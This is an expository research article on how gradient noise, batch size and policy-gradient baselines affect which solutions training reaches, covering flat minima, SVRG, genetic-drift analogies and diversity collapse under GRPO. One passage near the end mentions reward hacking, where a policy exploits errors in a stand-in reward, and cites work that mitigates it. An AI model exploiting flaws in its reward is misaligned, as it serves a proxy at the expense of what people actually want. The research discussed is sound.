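For years the main practical evidence that gradient noise matters came from batch size. Larger batches give less noisy gradients, and in 2016 Keskar and colleagues reported that networks trained with large batches generalized worse and reached sharper solutions. Others soon found that longer training and larger steps removed much of the difference. On CIFAR-100, HaoChen and colleagues found that adding label noise to large-batch training improved accuracy by about 15 percentage points, matching small-batch training. Adding Gaussian noise, at the best size they found, improved accuracy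 by only about 2 points.

These experiments show that noise can help. In *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues tested whether it is necessary by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 training images in every batch. They changed the training procedure step by step until the network generalized as well as one trained with SGD.

| Training procedure | Validation accuracy |
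|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, similar settings | 75.42% |
| Longer training with a new step-size schedule | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping added | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty and larger steps added | 95.68% |

These runs still used random crops and flips of the images. To remove that randomness too, the researchers prepared ten altered copies of the dataset in advance and never changed them. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, and SGD reached 95.20% on the same images.

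Longer training and clipping closed about 18 points of the original 20-point gap. Most of the apparent benefit of small batches in this experiment therefore came from easier optimization rather than from a preference among solutions that fit equally well. Closing the last two points required a penalty on the squared length of the gradient in each small block of data, a penalty that earlier theory had identified as an implicit effect of small-batch training. The experiment thus shows that noise is not necessary, but noise may still act as a regularizer when training has no explicit one.

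Training can also move toward flatness without noise. In the two-parameter network, the multiplier 1 − α²r² depends only on the size of the residual, so overshooting the perfect fit should work as well as a noisy label. *A New Algorithmic Approach for Finding Flat Minima* (Caporali, Altschuler and Hanin, 2026) demonstrates this on the same network. Its method uses no noise in this example, but makes the steps just large enough for the parameters to bounce back and forth across the curve of perfect fits. Starting from (2, 1), the parameters move toward (1, 1), and gradual damping then lets them settle.

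Something similar happens in ordinary training with large steps. Under full-batch gradient descent with step size α, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which measures curvature in the most sharply curved direction, tends to rise to about 2/α and then hover there. In *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability*, Ghosh, Cong and colleagues (2025) lowered it below this level by computing gradients at randomly perturbed parameters. On CIFAR-10, this gave flatter solutions and higher test accuracy for three kinds of network.

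Noise can therefore add to the bias toward flat solutions that large steps already create. A better baseline would leave the effect of large steps in place, and might strengthen it if engineers used the less noisy gradient to take larger steps.

### When flatness tracks generalization

A preference for flat solutions matters for new situations only if flatness is related to how a network behaves there. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, give one reason to expect a relationship. The first layer of a network multiplies the input x by a matrix of parameters, W₁. For an output f, this structure implies

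‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖/‖x‖)·‖∇f with respect to W₁‖

The left side measures how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. At a perfect fit under squared loss, the trace of the Hessian is the average squared gradient of the output with respect to all the parameters, so a small trace keeps the last factor small. If W₁ is not too large, a flat solution must respond smoothly to small changes in the training inputs. With further assumptions about the data, Ma and Ying derive a bound on test error.

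The condition on W₁ is necessary. In the network with output uvx, increasing u and decreasing v by the same factor makes the gradient with respect to u smaller, but it makes W₁ larger by that factor, so the bound on the output's sensitivity does not improve.

This is a simple case of the best-known objection to flatness. Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, credit the objection to Dinh and colleagues, who showed in 2017 that one can make a solution arbitrarily sharp without changing the function the network computes. One way to sharpen a solution in a network of rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, is to multiply the weights entering a unit by ten and divide the weights leaving it by ten.

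Rescaling shows that the trace of the Hessian cannot determine generalization by itself, but some better measure of flatness might. Researchers have since devised measures that rescaling does not affect. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) used two of them to compare image classifiers trained in different ways.

Networks trained with weight decay, data augmentation or sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a method designed to find flat solutions, often reached sharper solutions than networks trained without these techniques. They also generalized better and were often better calibrated and more robust. Among the networks trained with none of these techniques, however, flatter solutions had smaller gaps between training and test performance.

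Mason-Williams and colleagues interpret sharpness as partly reflecting the complexity of the function a network has learned. A classifier that draws a tight boundary between categories may need precise parameters, and the tight boundary may be correct. The comparison among similarly trained networks is more relevant to the conjecture about baselines, because changing a baseline does not change the data or the explicit regularizers. Even in that comparison, the relationship is a correlation, so it does not show that making a network flatter would improve it.

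Schliserman and colleagues prove that flat solutions need not generalize well. They construct smooth convex problems, which have no bad local minima, and count a solution as flat only if the training loss stays at zero throughout a ball around it. Some flat solutions still have a large error on new data, which does not shrink as the training set grows, while a sharp solution to the same problem generalizes as well as possible. An algorithm that explicitly seeks flatness can also end at a bad flat solution in settings where ordinary gradient descent generalizes optimally. The problems are artificial, but they rule out a general theorem that flatness is sufficient for good generalization.

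A less artificial example comes from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. When Caporali and colleagues fine-tuned it, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was 27 with their method and 486 with AdamW. The flatter model had a slightly worse validation loss, 3.28 against 3.18.

### Variance-reduced SGD

The closest supervised counterpart to a better baseline is stochastic variance-reduced gradient (SVRG), a version of SGD designed to make the gradient less noisy without changing its average. At intervals, the algorithm saves a snapshot of the parameters and computes the gradient there on the full dataset. It then corrects each batch gradient:

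corrected gradient = batch gradient now − (batch gradient at the snapshot − full gradient at the snapshot)

The bracket averages to zero over random batches, just as a baseline times the score averages to zero over actions. While the parameters are close to the snapshot, the bracket is also a good estimate of the error in the current batch's gradient, so subtracting it removes much of the noise.

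In convex problems, there is no theoretical sign that reducing gradient noise does harm. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Learning Theory of the SVRG*, proved that for smooth convex losses, the expected error of SVRG on new data exceeds the best achievable error by at most an amount proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. No algorithm can improve on that rate in general. They also proved an optimal rate, up to logarithmic factors, for strongly convex losses, which curve upward in every direction. But a strongly convex loss has only one minimum, so noise cannot affect which minimum is found. Neither result covers neural networks, where noise may matter because many solutions fit the training data perfectly.

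In experiments on networks, by contrast, Jin, Lin and Zhang (2019) found in *Towards Better Generalization* that SVRG had lower test accuracy than SGD in all 19 combinations of network and dataset they tested. They trained image classifiers with a practical version of SVRG that computes the snapshot gradient on a batch twice the usual size instead of the full dataset. The comparison is hard to interpret because their SGD used momentum and SVRG did not.

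They also ran a cleaner comparison by reversing the sign of the correction, so that the algorithm adds the bracket instead of subtracting it. This leaves the average gradient the same but increases the noise. Immediately after a snapshot, the usual correction removes the entire difference between the small batch and the larger one, while the reversed correction doubles it. The noisier version had higher test accuracy in all 19 combinations, by 0.2 to 2.5 percentage points. With ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, for example, it reached 73.1%, compared with 70.7% for the quieter version.

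This is the most direct evidence from supervised learning that a zero-mean correction can affect generalization by changing the noise. An important weakness is that Jin and colleagues reported results for the noisier version at the initial step size that worked better for it, then used the same step size for the quieter version. Less noisy gradients often tolerate larger steps, so tuning each version separately might have narrowed the difference. Unlike a baseline, SVRG also reduces the noise from choosing a batch of training examples.

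## Whether policy-gradient noise favours flatter policies

Label noise favours flat solutions because it persists after the network has fitted every example and is strongest where the loss curves most. Noise from an inaccurate baseline can have both properties, depending on how the policy turns the network's output into a random action.

### A wrong baseline acts like a noisy label

Systems with continuous actions, such as robots, often use a Gaussian policy. The network computes a mean action f, and the policy samples an action a from a normal distribution around f with standard deviation σ. If σ is fixed, the score is

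s = ((a − f)/σ²)·∇f = (z/σ)·∇f

Here ∇f is the gradient of the mean action with respect to the parameters, and z = (a − f)/σ is the action noise in units of its standard deviation.

If the baseline is too high by d, every advantage is too low by d, which changes the gradient estimate by

−(dz/σ)·∇f

The average of z is zero, so this change adds noise but no bias. In supervised learning with the loss ½(f − y)², a random error ε in the label y changes the step by ε·∇f. The two changes are the same if ε = −dz/σ. A baseline error of d therefore adds the same noise as random label errors with a standard deviation of d/σ. If σ is 0.2, a baseline error of 1 is equivalent to label errors with a standard deviation of 5.

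The two-parameter network shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the mean action is uv and the reward is −(a − 1)². Every pair with uv = 1 then earns the same expected reward, and u = v is again the flattest choice. With q = α(R − b)z/σ, one update is

u ← u + qv

v ← v + qu

which gives

u² − v² ← (u² − v²)(1 − q²)

This is the multiplier from the label-noise example, with the advantage times the action noise in place of the residual. On average, each step shrinks the imbalance between u² and v² by a fraction α²E[(R − b)²z²]/σ². When the mean action is on target, R = −σ²z², and the moments of the normal distribution give

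E[(R − b)²z²] = 6σ⁴ + (b + 3σ²)²

The table shows values calculated from these formulas with σ = 0.2 and a step size of 0.001, starting from u = 2 and v = 0.5. They are not results of a published experiment.

| Baseline | Steps to halve u² − v² | Typical fluctuation of the mean action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,000 | 0.18 |
| 0 (no baseline) | 1.2 million | 0.025 |
| −0.04 (value baseline) | 1.7 million | 0.021 |
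| −0.12 (minimum-variance baseline) | 2.9 million | 0.016 |

A baseline of 1 is a poor choice because no action earns more than 0, but it makes selection 79 times as fast as the value baseline does. Having no baseline seems harmless only because the rewards are close to zero. Without a baseline, adding 1 to every reward would cut the halving time to about 35,000 steps, even though the task would be unchanged.

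The last column shows the expected reward lost because the mean action fluctuates. Noise moves the mean away from its target and the gradient moves it back, so it keeps fluctuating. With a baseline of 1, the loss is about 0.034, nearly as much as the 0.04 that the policy loses by randomizing its actions. The loss from fluctuation shrinks as u and v become more equal, because the outputs of a flatter policy respond less to changes in its parameters. At (1, 1), the same baseline makes the mean action fluctuate by about 0.13.

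A bad baseline is also an inefficient way to get a flatter policy. The speed of selection depends on the squared step size times the noise variance, while the squared fluctuation depends on the step size times the noise variance. With the value baseline and a step size 8.9 times as large, the imbalance would still halve in 22,000 updates, but the mean action would fluctuate by only about 0.06. Averaging over a batch slows selection. With a baseline of 1 and 100 sampled actions per update, halving the imbalance would take about 2.2 million updates.

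As before, selection doesn't change behaviour in the two-parameter network, but it does in the lunch app that predicts ratings from the queue, the weather and the restaurant. Suppose the app's prediction becomes the mean of a Gaussian policy, and the reward is minus the squared distance between the sampled action and the rating. On the same training days, each update multiplies v₁v₂, the product of the queue and weather parameters, by 1 − 4q². The app therefore gradually stops using the queue and the weather, much sooner with a bad baseline than with a good one. At least in a toy problem, baseline quality can affect which of several reward-equivalent policies training reaches, and how that policy acts on a new kind of day.

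Many Gaussian policies also learn σ. As σ shrinks during training, the equivalent label noise d/σ grows. Han and Yang point out that a baseline with constant error may not stop this noise from growing without bound.

Noise of this size can make a policy collapse before the noise can favour one policy over another. In one of their experiments without a baseline, a single noisy step near the optimum reduced σ, which made the next gradients noisier, and the policy collapsed. A larger batch only delayed the collapse, while training with the exact gradient avoided it. They suggest an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random and so keeps the best σ above zero. In the worked example, a bonus with a weight of 0.08 would hold σ at 0.2.

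### Policies that become certain

Language models choose among separate options, usually with a softmax policy. The network gives each option a number, called a logit, and the policy picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. If one option is best, training keeps raising its logit relative to the others, and both the gradient noise and the curvature shrink toward zero.

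In the lunch app with ratings of 8 and 6, the variance of the gradient estimate without a baseline falls from 12.25 at even odds to 0.36 when the app picks noodles 99% of the time. At 99%, the curvature of the expected reward is only about 0.02.

In *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proved general versions of both facts for a single situation with one logit per action. The largest curvature in any direction is at most three times the length of the true gradient. If no two actions have the same average reward, the expected squared length of the gradient estimate is also at most a constant times the length of the true gradient. A baseline changes only the constant. They compare this with minibatch noise in supervised learning, which also shrinks to zero when the network fits every example.

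In the two-parameter network, let uv be the difference between the logits for noodles and sandwiches, with the same starting point and step size as before. Along the average path of training, the probability of noodles takes about 600,000 steps to reach 0.99995. By then the imbalance u² − v² has fallen by about 1.8% without a baseline and 0.05% with a baseline of 7. Even without a baseline, the next 600,000 steps reduce it by only about 0.06%. In the Gaussian policy, by contrast, selection continues at a steady rate throughout training.

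Vanishing curvature also makes flatness a poor guide to a policy's quality. The lunch app's expected reward is just as flat when the app picks sandwiches 99% of the time as when it picks noodles 99% of the time. A softmax policy can always make its expected reward flatter by putting more probability on one action, whether or not that action is the best one.

Noise can therefore select among softmax policies only if it acts before they become nearly deterministic or if something keeps them from becoming deterministic.

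### How entropy and KL terms keep the noise alive

Two common additions to the reward, the entropy bonus and a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, keep the policy from becoming fully certain. The KL penalty lowers the reward as the policy moves away from a reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning.

With an entropy bonus of weight τ, the lunch app receives R − τ ln π(a) instead of R. At τ = 1, the best policy picks noodles 88% of the time. Both choices then earn the same adjusted reward:

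8 − ln 0.88 = 6 − ln 0.12 = 8.13

A baseline of 8.13 therefore removes all the noise, and a baseline that is off by d leaves noise with covariance d²F, where F is the Fisher matrix. The curvature of the adjusted objective at the same point is τF, so the noise covariance is exactly proportional to the curvature, as it is for label noise.

The same argument applies to a KL penalty and to networks of any size, provided that the network can represent the best adjusted policy in every situation, the baseline error has the same size everywhere, and each sampled reward includes the entropy or KL term. If the size of the baseline error varies between situations, the noise favours flatter policies most strongly where the error is largest.

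In the version of the app whose logit difference is uv, the imbalance near this optimum would take about 100,000 steps to halve without a baseline and 5.2 million with a baseline of 7. A baseline of 8.13 would stop selection. A leave-one-out baseline would also stop it, because every sampled answer has the same adjusted reward at the optimum.

This setting is the most favourable to the conjecture, because a perfect baseline would remove the lasting selection pressure. It is less clear how often language models train in such a setting. They may stop well short of the adjusted optimum. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) also note in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that recent projects with rule-based rewards have dropped the KL penalty.

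### When noise and curvature do not match

In the examples so far, there was only one output for the noise to disturb, or an entropy term lined the noise up with the curvature. In general the two need not match. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, quote a formula for the Hessian of a policy's objective. For a single decision, it is equivalent to

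Hessian = E[(R − b)(s sᵀ + ∇² ln π)]

The baseline affects the noise covariance, in which the squared advantage (R − b)² multiplies s sᵀ. It does not affect the Hessian, because the matrix that multiplies R − b there averages to zero.

A robot arm might have two joints and a reward that depends only on the first. If both joints have the same σ, a baseline error adds as much noise to the second joint's mean action as to the first's. The reward has no curvature with respect to the second joint's action, so nothing corrects the resulting changes in its mean. The noise then causes a random walk among policies with equal reward rather than a drift toward flat ones. This doesn't happen with label noise in supervised learning, which disturbs only outputs that the loss also constrains.

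The supervised theorems also assume a fixed set of examples, whereas a policy's actions partly determine which situations it is trained on. If a noisy update leads a robot to stop entering the kitchen, the kitchen no longer contributes to the gradient or its noise. Later updates can change how the robot would act there without affecting its reward. The set of policies with equal reward is therefore larger than it would be if the robot still visited every room, and the noise near each policy in the set depends on which rooms the robot visits under that policy.

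Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues suggest measuring the flatness of a Gaussian policy by the trace of the Fisher matrix for the mean action. With a fixed σ and one action dimension, this trace equals the average of ‖∇f‖² divided by σ². Label noise minimizes the same average in the theorem of Blanc and colleagues, so the measure connects the two fields. However, two policies with the same mean action can have different traces just because one is more random.

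### Temperature and wide peaks

Physics offers another way to think about noise. A hot system can jump over barriers that trap a cold one. Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022), in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, applied this idea to the natural policy gradient. For two actions with fixed rewards r₁ and r₂, they approximate the average change in the probability p of the first action as

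αp(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂) + (α²/2)(1 − 2p)m

where m = (1 − p)(r₁ − b)² + p(r₂ − b)². The term with r₁ − r₂ moves the policy toward the better action, and the term with m pushes it back toward even odds. In the lunch app at p = 0.9, m is 38.8 without a baseline and 1 with a baseline of 7. A poor baseline therefore gives a much stronger push away from certainty, although the push remains small if the learning rate is small.

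For problems with many interacting choices, they mapped training onto a model of a disordered magnet and found that the square root of the learning rate acts as an effective temperature. A higher learning rate smooths a rugged landscape and helps the policy escape poor local maxima. The baseline does not appear in this result. It might have an indirect effect, because they take the temperature to be proportional to the strength of the random motion, but they do not derive one.

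A higher temperature also does not necessarily lead to flatter policies. A physical system at a fixed temperature is more likely to be in a wide valley than in a narrow one of equal depth, but this standard result assumes that noise is equally strong everywhere and in every direction. The strength of policy-gradient noise varies with both location and direction.

*On the Sample Complexity and Metastability of Heavy-tailed Policy Search* (Bedi, Parayil and colleagues, 2021) gives the closest result on wide peaks. It studies policies that occasionally choose extreme actions, such as those based on the Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails than the Gaussian. It models the resulting gradient noise as a process with occasional large jumps. Such a process can leave a peak in one jump, so the time it stays depends mainly on the peak's width, and it tends to end up on wider peaks. Under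 Gaussian noise, a policy has to move down from a peak gradually, and the time before it leaves grows exponentially with the height of the drop.

They tested this on a car between two hills, with a reward of 10 at one goal and 500 at the other. The car started near the smaller reward. It reached the larger one with the Cauchy policy but ended at the smaller one with a Gaussian policy of the same fixed scale.

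In these theorems, the tail of the policy's action distribution varies, but the baseline does not. A baseline mostly rescales the noise, which would matter greatly in the Gaussian case. Halving the noise there raises the exponential factor in the waiting-time formula to the fourth power, so a factor of 1,000 becomes a trillion. But the theorems assume isolated peaks with valleys between them, so they do not cover movement within a connected region of equally good policies, where the supervised theory is strongest.

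Training a Gaussian policy can also favour wide peaks without any gradient noise. The policy samples actions around its mean, so its expected reward is an average over nearby actions. *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2018) bases training algorithms on this smoothing. Suppose one bell-shaped reward peak has height 10 and width 0.05, and another has height 8 and width 1. With σ at 0.2, a policy centred on the narrow peak earns about 2.4 on average, and one centred on the wide peak earns about 7.8. Training should therefore lead to the wide peak even if the gradient is exact, and no baseline can change that. An experiment that finds flat policies needs to separate the effect of random actions from the effect of noise in the updates.

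Ackermann and colleagues give a reason to want flat policies when the reward is an imperfect stand-in for what people want. They consider a Gaussian policy with fixed σ and assume that the true reward changes gradually with the action. A sharp peak in the stand-in reward must then contain errors, and policies at flat maxima are less likely to exploit such peaks. But they get flatness by penalizing the size of the gradient, and *Flat-RLVR* (2026) similarly uses sharpness-aware minimization to train language models. Neither method depends on baseline noise. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that seeking flatness might make matters worse if the stand-in reward has a flat but wrong maximum.

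Even where the label-noise mathematics carries over, the resulting regularization can be harmful. *DR3* (2021) applies the mathematics to temporal-difference learning, in which a network learns to predict future rewards partly from its own later predictions. The implicit regularizer there can make the network's internal representations of successive situations too similar, which is associated with poor performance. *DR3* adds an explicit penalty to counteract this effect.

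Gradient noise can also affect which policy is learned without favouring flatter ones. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) analyses a continuous-time version of softmax policy gradient without a baseline, in which the noise comes from random rewards. In its example, two actions are nearly equally good and many others are much worse. As the policy abandons the bad actions, noise can make it almost certain of one of the two good ones before it has learned which is better, so training in effect picks between them at random. To avoid this, the learning rate must be no larger than about the square of the gap between their rewards. For a gap of 0.1, that means a learning rate of around 0.01, up to a constant factor.

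## Random drift among actions that earn the same reward

When two actions earn the same reward, the expected reward is equally flat everywhere, so a preference for flatness favors neither action, but gradient noise can still move the policy toward one of them. Suppose the owner of the lunch app likes the noodle bar and the sandwich shop equally, and every lunch earns a reward of 1. As in the app's first version, θ sets the probability p of noodles.

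The expected gradient is zero at every p, but a noodle lunch still changes θ by α(1 − b)(1 − p), and a sandwich lunch changes it by −α(1 − b)p. With a step size of 0.1, even odds and no baseline, θ moves by 0.05, and p moves by about 0.0125 toward whichever place the app picked. With a baseline of 1, every advantage is zero, so θ and p stay the same.

The last column of the table comes from a small-step approximation.

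| Baseline | First change in p | Average number of lunches until one place has probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0125 | 5,100 |
| 0.5 | 0.006 | 21,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.00125 | 510,000 |
| 1 | 0 | never |
| 2 | 0.0125 | 5,100 |

The app drifts as much with a baseline of 2 as with none, but the skew is reversed. At p = 0.9 without a baseline, nine lunches in ten raise θ by 0.01 and the tenth lowers it by 0.09. With a baseline of 2, nine in ten lower θ by 0.01 and the tenth raises it by 0.09.

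In this example, only noise decides the outcome, and a better baseline removes it. The noise has no bias toward noodles or sandwiches, so from even odds, half of all runs drift to each. It does tend to leave the app nearly certain of one place, because the steps are smallest there and the app takes a long time to get away. Since θ follows an unbiased random walk, it eventually swings back, but the reversals take longer and longer.

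### Selection, mutation and genetic drift

Biologists call this kind of wandering genetic drift. Even when two variants of a gene are equally good for their carriers, chance differences in who has offspring change how common each variant is, and in a small population one variant eventually takes over. Fabbricatore and Palyulin found that the natural policy gradient for two actions follows nearly the same equation that the geneticist Motoo Kimura used for two competing variants, with an action's probability in place of a variant's frequency.

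In their equation for the average change in p, the term with the reward difference corresponds to selection. The term that pushes p toward even odds corresponds to mutation, which keeps bringing back the rarer variant. Genetic drift corresponds to the random part of the motion. If both actions have average reward r and reward variance σ², the variance of one step's change in p is approximately

α²p(1 − p)[σ² + (r − b)²]

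In a population of N carriers, the variance per generation is p(1 − p)/N. The two match if

N = 1 / (α²[σ² + (r − b)²])

The baseline sets an effective population size for the drift. With fixed rewards of 1 and a step size of 0.1, using no baseline is like having a population of 100, and a baseline of 0.9 is like having one of 10,000. A baseline of 1 corresponds to an infinite population, which has no drift.

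Unlike in a small population, the mutation term here contains the same factor σ² + (r − b)² as the drift term, so a better baseline weakens mutation and drift together. For tied actions, the two balance so that p never settles and, in the long run, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

The algorithm departs from this equation when the policy is nearly certain to pick one action, because the natural gradient divides each step by the probability of the sampled action. Suppose the app uses natural gradients without a baseline and picks noodles 99% of the time. Every noodle lunch then raises θ by about 0.1, and the app has roughly a 90% chance of never trying sandwiches again.

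### Several correct answers to one question

Ties are common when language models train on right-or-wrong rewards. A mathematics problem may have many valid solutions, and an automatic checker gives each a reward of 1. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that the expected reward depends only on V, the total probability of a correct answer. A model that always writes the same correct solution therefore scores as well as one that varies among ten.

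Researchers measure the loss of variety with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Training often raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k for large k. Random drift could explain this, but the expected gradient also favours whichever correct answer is already more common. If each answer has its own logit, and two correct answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the average change in ln(p₁/p₂) per step is

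α(1 − V)(p₁ − p₂)

When two answers are both correct, the model samples the more likely one more often, so that answer earns credit more often. The baseline does not change this average effect. The effect fades as the expected reward V approaches one, but it can be large before then. Suppose a model starts with two correct answers at 20% and 10% and one wrong answer at 70%. If training follows the exact gradient, with no sampling noise, the first correct answer is about 5 times as likely as the second when the model is right 90% of the time, and about 14 times as likely at 99%.

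Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, reach a different conclusion about GRPO. In their model, the expected update leaves the ratios between correct answers unchanged, and only noise from finite batches makes the policy drift until it concentrates on a few of them. The conclusions differ because they model training as a natural-gradient flow, which removes the faster growth that common answers would otherwise have, so all correct answers grow at the same proportional rate. Neither model is exact for a real network, because its answers share parameters.

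The noise term in their equation depends on the batch size but not on the advantages. In GRPO, if every answer in a group is correct, the advantages are all zero and the group causes no update. So once a model almost always answers a question correctly, GRPO has much less drift than the equation implies.

### What the baseline changes among correct answers

The expected gradient cannot break an exact tie between two correct answers, so noise has to do it. If they are the only correct answers and are equally likely, the variance of the change in ln(p₁/p₂) from one sampled answer is

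α²(1 − b)²V

When the model is right 90% of the time, a value baseline of 0.9 makes this variance 100 times smaller than with no baseline. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes the variance about 11 times larger.

A baseline of 1 would eliminate this noise at any accuracy. Only wrong answers would then cause updates, and each would raise the logits of tied correct answers by the same amount. But the total gradient noise could be much larger. If a model is right 10% of the time and makes many different mistakes, a baseline of 1 gives about ten times the total variance of the value baseline. The baseline with the least total noise therefore may not best preserve variety, because drift depends only on noise in the directions that separate the tied answers.

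Lochab and colleagues directly observed a policy breaking ties between equally rewarded actions in a controlled experiment. They trained a softmax policy with GRPO for 300 steps on 20 possible outputs, three of which were correct. They used five random seeds for each of three starting points.

When the three correct outputs were equally likely at the start, every run still collapsed onto one of them. Noise determined which one, with three runs collapsing onto the first output and one onto each of the others. When the starting probabilities had the ratio 4:2:1, all five runs collapsed onto the most likely output. The same happened at 1.5:1.2:1, so even a modest lead at the start was enough to decide the outcome. The total probability of a correct output stayed high in all the runs, so the reward did not reveal the collapse.

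The experiment did not vary the baseline, so it does not show how much a less noisy gradient would have delayed the collapse from a uniform start. According to the formula above, a fixed baseline of 1 should have prevented the collapse, because the three correct outputs would have received identical updates.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) presents a stronger theorem. It states that with several equally good actions and one bad one, both REINFORCE without a baseline and GRPO converge to a single good action with probability one. For REINFORCE, the proof has a gap. If u is the one-step change in the log-ratio of the leading action's probability to a rival's, the proof requires the average of e^(−u) to be below one. It shows only that the average of e^u is above one, which does not imply this. Once the bad action's probability is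 negligible, the log-ratio of two good actions' probabilities follows the same unbiased walk as in the lunch app. The policy then puts nearly all its probability on one action most of the time, but does not settle on one permanently.

Permanent collapse is more plausible for GRPO. A group causes an update only if it contains both correct and wrong answers, and in such groups the more common correct answer gains probability on average. Every update therefore combines noise with a systematic push toward that answer.

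Dang and colleagues also prove that if REINFORCE converges with a KL penalty, the good actions keep the relative probabilities they had in the initial policy. The penalty opposes both the systematic advantage of common answers and the random drift, but it cannot make the model more varied than it was at the start.

### The cost in language models

To counter the collapse, Lochab and colleagues modified GRPO. Their method, UCPO, gives larger advantages to correct answers to which the model currently assigns low probability, and smaller advantages to those with high probability. The total advantage of the correct answers stays the same. They compared UCPO with ordinary GRPO on five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average scores in percent.

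| Model | pass@1, GRPO | pass@1, UCPO | pass@64, GRPO | pass@64, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.75 | 39.71 | 74.81 | 78.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.38 | 47.62 | 79.69 | 83.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.05 | 33.94 | 68.37 | 73.19 |

Pass@64 rose by 3.5 to 4.8 points, while pass@1 barely changed for the two larger models and fell by 2 points for the smallest. The 7-billion-parameter distilled model's largest gain over GRPO was 10 points on AIME 2024, which is only three problems because the test has 30. The correct solutions also differed more from one another. On average, 21.5% of the mathematical expressions in a correct solution appeared in no other correct solution to the same problem, compared with 18.2% under GRPO.

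These gains suggest that GRPO concentrates on too few solutions, but they don't show that noise is the cause. UCPO counteracts both random drift and the systematic advantage of common answers, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

Models can also lose variety without any policy-gradient noise. Dang and colleagues used ordinary supervised learning to fine-tune Gemma-2-2B on worked solutions to school mathematics problems, and sampled 100 solutions to each test problem at successive points in training. The final answers, the sequences of arithmetic operations and the wording all became less varied. A fall in pass@k during reinforcement learning is therefore not enough to show that drift has occurred.

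### Random rewards

So far a correct answer has always earned the same reward, and a suitable baseline could cancel the noise between tied answers. This is impossible if the reward is itself random. Suppose the lunch app's owner rates every meal 1 or 0 by tossing a coin. The expected gradient is again zero, but the average squared advantage is

E[(R − b)²] = 0.25 + (0.5 − b)²

The best baseline, 0.5, only halves this quantity, from 0.5 to 0.25. With a step size of 0.1, the app takes about 10,000 lunches on average to reach the point of choosing one place with 95% probability if it has no baseline, and about 21,000 with the best baseline. In the population analogy, the baseline increases the number of carriers from 200 to 400 but cannot make it infinite.

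*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that GRPO's advantages under coin-flip rewards are symmetric around zero. They average to zero, but individual advantages are rarely zero. With eight answers per group, only one group in 128 has all-equal rewards and so causes no update. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also roughly doubles the advantages under these rewards.

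Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, treat coin-flip rewards as a special case of an unreliable checker. They define J as the probability that the checker accepts a correct answer minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one. In their model of GRPO, the probability of wrong answers falls on average if J is positive and rises if J is negative. If J is zero, as it is for coin-flip rewards, the probability doesn't change on average and only sampling noise moves it. The size of this noise is proportional to the learning rate and to 1/√G, where G is the number of answers in each group. They too compare this noise to genetic drift.

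They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs on 10,239 problems, with five runs per setting. They deliberately corrupted the unit tests' verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. The results after 1,410 steps were as follows:

| J | Problems solved at first attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 (correct verdicts) | 20.8% |
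| 0 (coin flips) | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.16% |

With coin-flip rewards, accuracy hardly changed. This fits the idea that noise alone does not push the policy in a consistent direction, at least not one that affects accuracy on this task. However, average accuracy is a poor measure of drift, because five runs could settle into quite different styles of program and still solve the same share of problems. Detecting that would require comparing the programs themselves.

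Other experiments with random rewards have produced conflicting results. Chen and colleagues report that Shao and colleagues found large gains on the MATH500 benchmark for Qwen-Math models but not for several other model families. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen-Math had probably already trained on MATH500 problems, and suggested that random rewards mainly reinforced memorized solutions. Oertell and colleagues found no consistent improvement and sometimes a decline. In their own experiments, Chen and colleagues also observed gains in Llama and QwQ models, which memorization by Qwen-Math cannot explain.

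Pure drift would not be expected to produce such gains, but most of these systems also use PPO's clipping rule. This rule removes the incentive to raise a token's probability further once it has risen by more than a set fraction, often 20%, since the model generated the batch. With a 20% limit, a token's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6 before the rule takes effect, but only from 0.01 to 0.012. Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to this asymmetry, which they thought amplified solutions the model already tended to produce.

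Chen and colleagues derive a bound on the resulting bias and conclude that it is too small to provide a useful learning signal. They find that clipping makes the policy more deterministic, but they do not think this explains the gains either. They instead explain the gains with a model of how random rewards become misaligned with correct answers. Rad and colleagues calculate that for small steps, clipping leaves the average update unchanged to first order. Its effect on determinism would then have to come from higher-order terms, and random drift also changes the policy's average behaviour at that order. An experiment that leaves clipping on therefore cannot easily distinguish the effect of clipping from that of drift. Taking one gradient step per batch avoids the problem, because the probabilities have not changed when the model computes the update, so clipping never takes effect.

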